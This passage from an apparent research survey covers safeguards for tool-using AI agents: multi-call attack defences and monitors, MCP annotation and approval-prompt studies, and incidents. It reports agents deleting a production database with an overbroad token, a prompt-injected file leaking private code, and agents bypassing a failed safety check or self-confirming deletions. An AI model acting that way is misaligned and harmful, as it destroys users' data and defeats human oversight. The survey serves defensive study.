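Li and colleagues point out that CaMeL does not stop STAC's attacks, because CaMeL trusts the user's instructions and in STAC the attacker is the user. CaMeL's policies could still require confirmation for a sensitive call, and a monitor that checks business rules could block some harmful sequences.

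### Looking for copied text and suspicious patterns

AGATE reduces the spread of labels by looking for text the agent has copied. It records the content and file paths the agent reads, then searches later calls for matches before data leaves a protected area. It also ties each approval to exact arguments, a time limit and a number of uses. It uses no language model for these decisions.

Matching text can block harmless calls and miss attacks. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, 6 of 11 harmless file-processing tasks triggered at least one refusal, because agents often have good reasons to copy text. An attack that rewrote the data before sending it got past the check. Labels would still cover rewritten data, but they would also cover everything else the model wrote after reading the original data.

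*ChainWatch* (Narayan, Jyoti and Singh, 2026) proposes a detector that looks for the pattern of an attack instead. It would sit between an MCP client and its servers and describe each call with 20 numerical features, such as how sensitive its arguments look and whether it sends data outside. A hidden Markov model, which infers unseen stages from a series of observations, would assign the call to one of six stages of an attack, from exploring the tools to sending out data. Five rules would then examine the last ten calls. One of them would block a call that sends out sensitive data read a few calls earlier.

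Narayan and colleagues haven't built ChainWatch. They traced five known attacks through the design by hand, using made-up feature values, so there is no detection rate or false-alarm rate to compare with the other defences. They expect that a rule about sensitive data moving across several servers could flag legitimate business tasks. The rule about sending data might cause the same problem in the shop, because in Lena's correct trace the agent also reads her order and then emails her about it. Distinguishing that email from an attack would require information about who may read the data, which information-flow labels record.

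A detector based on known attacks can also miss new ones. A chain that spreads its steps over more than ten calls might not fit in ChainWatch's window. Li and colleagues report that a monitor called MAGE greatly reduced the success of STAC's attacks in tests on recordings of them. Nobody has tested it against an attacker who changes the chain after being blocked.

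## What deployed tools, applications and incidents show

In the experiments and attack studies described so far, researchers chose the tools and what would go wrong. In practice, a business connects tools written by strangers to an application with its own default settings, and its employees may not read the approval prompts. Surveys of published software cover the tools and settings, but the evidence on what goes wrong comes mainly from people at the companies involved.

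### What 98,291 tools declare

Trofimov and Novikov measured how often servers use MCP's four annotations, which are optional hints about side effects. On 27 July 2026 they copied the official MCP registry, which listed 18,688 distinct servers. About half had no remote address, because users install and run them on their own machines. Trofimov and Novikov left these out to avoid running other people's code. They requested tool lists from the remaining 9,234, and 4,838 returned at least one tool. Nearly all the others failed to connect.

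The responding servers offered 98,291 tools, and 74.0 percent of these set at least one annotation. But a single publisher, Pipeworx, supplied 44,227 of the tools, or 45 percent, and set all four annotations on every one. The figures look different without it:

| Share of tools | All tools | Without Pipeworx |
|---|---|---|
| At least one annotation | 74.0% | 52.8% |
| All four annotations | 61.7% | 30.3% |
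| `destructiveHint` set on a read-only tool, where it has no meaning | 52.8% | 26.0% |
| `destructiveHint` set where it applies | 12.9% | 11.7% |
| Marked as destructive | 3.1% | 3.2% |

Most tools with a destructiveness label are also marked as read-only, so the label adds nothing for them. The label applies to only 12.9 percent of tools, and this figure barely depends on Pipeworx. About three quarters of the labels that apply mark the tool as non-destructive, which fits the protocol's defaults, since they already treat unlabelled tools as destructive.

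Afsar covered some of the locally run servers that the census left out. He drew 400 at random from those published for JavaScript and tried to start each one once. Of these, 195 worked and 150 did not start. The working servers offered 2,766 tools. None had a fatal error in its JSON Schema, but 58.8 percent had no annotations. Each server with tools had annotations on either all of them (72 servers) or none (122). Whether a tool has annotations therefore seems to depend more on its developer's habits than on what the tool does.

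*Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) found a similar contrast in another collection of 1,856 tools. All had an input schema, but only 325 had annotations and only 234 had an output schema. The shop's proposed use of a `status` field in the output schema to report an unknown payment outcome would therefore be unusual.

Each of these samples covers only a small part of the tools developers have written. Tang, Chen and Xiao (2026) extracted 1.3 million tools from public source code for *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol*.

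### Whether the declarations are true

Trofimov and Novikov didn't call any tools, so their census can't show whether a tool marked as read-only changes anything. To check that, researchers have to run or read the tool's code.

In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 1,000 code repositories from the registry, the 200 most popular and 800 chosen at random. A program flagged tools that looked destructive, and two language models then classified a sample of 366 based on their code. A tool counted as destructive if a call could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send a message, move money or run arbitrary commands. Human annotators checked 60 of the tools and agreed with the models about the type of protection for 58.

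After adjusting for tools that the program had missed, Yao and colleagues estimated how servers protect their destructive tools:

| Protection on the server's side | Estimated share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None, and no destructive label | 70% | 43–88% |
| A destructive label only | 20% | 6–44% |
| A confirmation that the model can give itself | 8.9% | 4–16% |
| A question to a person, skipped if the application can't show it | 0.2% | Not given |
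| A refusal unless a person has answered | 0.5% | Not given |

The first two percentages have very wide intervals, but their total, 90 percent, is more certain (82 to 95 percent). Tools in the third row typically have an argument such as `confirm`, which offers little protection because the model sets it to true itself. In one test, users asked to have a note deleted, and a DeepSeek model set the argument on its first call in 135 of 160 runs without asking the user.

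Some labels also contradict the code. Yao and colleagues estimate that 5.4 percent of the destructive tools the program flagged lacked any confirmation and were labelled read-only or non-destructive. Including the tools the program missed raises this to at least 10.6 percent. Not all of these labels are false, because the study's definition of "destructive" is broader than MCP's. For example, the study would count `send_email` as destructive, but MCP lets the shop label it non-destructive.

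Tool descriptions can also be wrong. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared descriptions with code for 19,200 tools on 2,214 servers. Its program, DCIChecker, asks a language model whether the two agree, asks it separately to look for a mismatch, and has it settle any conflict between the answers. The program flagged 1,907 tools, or 9.93 percent. Undeclared side effects were the main problem in about a quarter of these. In the most common kind of mismatch, the description promised something that the code didn't do.

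According to its description, one tool for placing orders on a currency exchange would ask the user for explicit approval, but its code submitted the order directly. Another tool was described as converting PDF files locally, but it uploaded them to an outside service. A model that relied on these descriptions would treat both tools as safer than they are.

The 9.93 percent figure may be too high. In a test on 400 real tools, DCIChecker wrongly flagged 8 of the 203 whose descriptions were accurate. If it wrongly flagged accurate descriptions at the same rate in the full survey, roughly a third of its 1,907 flags would be false alarms, but more than a thousand tools would still have misleading descriptions.

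### What applications do before a call

An application can request approval even if the server doesn't. In *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026) examined 1,723 open-source applications that use MCP servers. They developed categories by hand on 50 applications and used a language model to classify the rest from selected files. In a check of 30 applications, 96.5 percent of the model's labels were correct.

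| Control | Share of applications |
|---|---|
| Logs at least some MCP activity | 90.8% |
| Lets the user switch servers or tools on and off | 77.2% |
| Can stop a call until a person approves it | 37.2% |
| Neither a switch nor an approval step | 20.0% |

The shop uses a switch to decide in advance whether the agent may use `refund_order` at all. Once the tool is on, a mistaken refund of 84 dollars for one lamp goes through as easily as the correct one. A log would help the shop find the mistake later.

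The figure of 37.2 percent covers all kinds of software, including developers' testing tools, where approval matters less. It also shows only that an approval step exists in the code. Yao and colleagues traced what happens under default settings in 41 popular open-source hosts (25 finished applications and 16 kits for building agents). Seven prompted a person for approval before ordinary MCP calls. OpenAI's Codex CLI used the annotations to decide whether to prompt, and another host used a language model to judge each call. The other 32, including all 16 kits, had no approval step unless someone added or enabled one.

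The surveys don't always agree about individual applications. Majeed and colleagues cite 5ire as an application that asks before each call, but Yao and colleagues found no approval step in its default setup. Li and Gao (2025) found in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* that Cline asked before each call by default, but Yao and colleagues later found that it didn't. The software may have changed between studies, or the researchers may have examined different settings. Anyone deploying one of these applications would have to test the exact version they install.

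Marking a tool as destructive did not change what 39 of the 41 hosts did before a call. Those that asked for approval would have asked without the label, and the others ignored it. This weakens the case for correct labels as a safeguard today, and may also explain why so few developers label their tools correctly.

Some server developers leave out confirmation because they expect the application to provide it. A server for mapping software skips its own check by default "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves." To measure how often neither the server nor the application requires confirmation, Yao and colleagues paired each destructive tool in their sample with each of the 25 applications. In 60.7 percent of pairs, no person had to approve the call. Adding seven closed-source applications, including Claude Code and Cursor, lowered this to 47.5 percent. Both percentages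 give every application equal weight, regardless of how widely it is used, and do not measure how often actual calls run without approval.

Yao and colleagues also calculated what would happen if the defaults changed. If every application could show users a server's questions, the share without approval would fall only from 60.7 to 56.7 percent, because few servers ask any. If every application asked before running any tool not marked as read-only or non-destructive, the share would fall to 5.4 percent, but users would get many more unnecessary prompts. Among flagged tools that turned out to be harmless, the share of pairs that led to a prompt would rise from 32.5 to 82.6 percent.

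### How people answer approval prompts

More permission prompts help only if people read them. Anthropic has published the most data on this, from its coding agent Claude Code. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93 percent of permission prompts, and the later post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97 percent. Most commands are probably harmless and a careful person would approve them too, so these rates don't prove that users were careless.

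The later post describes a more informative experiment. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

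Anthropic used these results to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check called auto mode, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in an artificial environment with none of their own code at risk, so people guarding their own database might do better. The decline over a session is harder to explain this way, because the same conditions applied to everyone.

Other evidence also suggests that frequent prompts wear people down. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking them, and in 31 the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do. A prompt to run `python3 setup.py`, for example, looks routine, but the script can contain anything. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction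 Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in products show only a raw command on one line. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving rather than growing trust.

By June 2026, 62 percent of Claude Code users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

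People seem to pay more attention when they have something substantial to judge. Claude Code users rejected 39 percent of the plans it presented for approval, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. Part of this gap may exist because plans need changes more often, but it still suggests that the shop should ask its employees rarely and show them useful facts. An employee who sees only `refund_order` and three arguments can't tell that 84 dollars is too much for Lena's refund, so the prompt could also show the price of one lamp and any earlier refunds. It could appear only for refunds above a certain amount.

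Auto mode sends riskier actions to a language model that decides whether the user authorized them. This model blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands shown to the testers. The testers rejected only six commands that it would have allowed, so requiring their approval as well would have added little in this experiment. An earlier version did less well on real mistakes, missing 17 percent of 52 actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the action as dangerous but misclassified it as authorized. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

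### Why incidents don't give a failure rate

People report incidents that are harmful or surprising, and rarely mention tasks that went well. The 290 reports of damaged files therefore can't show how often agents damage files, because nobody knows how many sessions they came from. Surveys of code show which checks are missing, but not how often an agent would have needed them.

Anthropic's figures from real use come closer to a rate of harm. In May and June 2026, Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions that its safety software had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Anthropic doesn't report the rate among all sessions, which is presumably much lower. People who choose auto mode may give the agent different work, so the comparison doesn't show that auto mode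 caused the difference.

Incidents are still useful for identifying which check was missing. The cases below come from an affected customer, a security demonstration and a company's internal log.

### PocketOS loses its database

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations and payments. AI Incident Database's *Railway API* dates the deletion of its live database to 24 April 2026. In his account, the founder, Jer Crane, blames a Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6. The agent took nine seconds to delete the database and the backups stored with it, using a single call to Railway, the company that hosted the data.

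The agent had found an access token, a string that authorizes requests to Railway. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but the agent used it to call `volumeDelete`, which removes a storage volume. The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* quotes Crane's complaint that Railway gave no warning that the token could also delete storage.

No one has reported that the call violated a schema. Railway's interface uses GraphQL, a query language that checks argument types, and it accepted the request. A volume's identifier has the right type whether the volume holds test data or a company's reservations. The agent's instructions forbade destructive actions without approval, according to Particle.news' *AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, but nothing enforced them when it made the call.

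Several ordinary checks could have prevented or limited the damage:

| Missing check | Effect |
|---|---|
| A token that permits only changes to domains | Railway would have refused the call |
| A lookup of what the volume contained before any deletion | The agent's software could have blocked the call |
| A confirmation from a person, outside the model | The call would have waited |
| A delay before Railway erased anything | PocketOS could have cancelled the deletion |
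| Backups on a different volume | PocketOS could have restored recent data at once |

A runtime monitor could enforce the second check, but it might miss a request the agent sends directly from the command line. The narrower token would work however the agent sent the request, because Railway itself would check the token.

The disruption lasted more than 30 hours. Rental companies reconstructed bookings from payment records, calendars and emails while PocketOS restored older data. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds* reports that the data was eventually recovered. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said that the company had restored the data and had added delayed deletion to an old part of its interface that didn't have it. Particle.news' *PocketOS Data Restored After AI Agent Wipe* gives the delay as 48 hours. In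 effect, Railway now holds deletions before carrying them out, as Atomix does with irreversible calls.

Crane blames Cursor and Railway, but PocketOS had also stored the token where the agent could find it. He published the agent's later explanation, according to which it had guessed and hadn't checked which environments the volume belonged to. The model generated this explanation in answer to his question, so it isn't a reliable record of why the agent made the call. The missing checks are better evidence because they don't depend on the model's account of itself.

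### Private code leaks through GitHub

In May 2025 the security company Invariant Labs showed how an agent could leak private code through GitHub's MCP tools. According to Shen and colleagues' summary, a developer's assistant read a malicious file in a public repository. Instructions in the file led it to call a second tool, which sent out data from the developer's private repositories.

Both tools worked as designed, and Shen and colleagues mention no malformed call. Sandboxing the assistant didn't help, because it already had permission to read the private data. A rule that no session may use both public and private repositories would have stopped the leak. The information-flow labels described earlier would also have stopped it, because the public isn't permitted to read private code.

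Shen and colleagues list this among real-world incidents, but it was a demonstration, so it shows that the attack was possible and not how often anyone used it. In a real case, the owner could replace a leaked password but could not make leaked code secret again.

### Mistakes inside Anthropic

Anthropic keeps a log of its agents' misbehaviour. Its two posts on auto mode describe several cases, some of them adapted for publication. The third column gives a check that would have stopped each one:

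| Task | What the agent did | Missing check |
|---|---|---|
| "Clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a program) | Listed the branches on the shared server, selected some by name and issued a command to delete them | Ask whether the user meant shared branches |
| "Cancel my job" | Chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it | Compare the job's owner with the user |
| Deploy a program | Failed a safety check, then tried again with an option that skips it | Allow deployment only after the check passes |
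| Provide read-only access to billing | Reached for a role with full control of the account | Compare the role with the request |
| A long-running session | Tried to stop processes across about 2,000 groups of programs and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors | Limit how much one command can affect |

Auto mode blocked the last two attempts. Anthropic doesn't report how its staff recovered from the earlier cases, or whether anyone lost work. It attributes the log's main examples to an "overeager" model, one that tried to help but took more initiative than the user wanted.

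A schema would catch few of these mistakes. Another person's job has an identifier of the same form as the user's own. The option that skips the safety check is a permitted argument, and some deployments may need it. A runtime monitor could block that option until a person approves it for the specific deployment.
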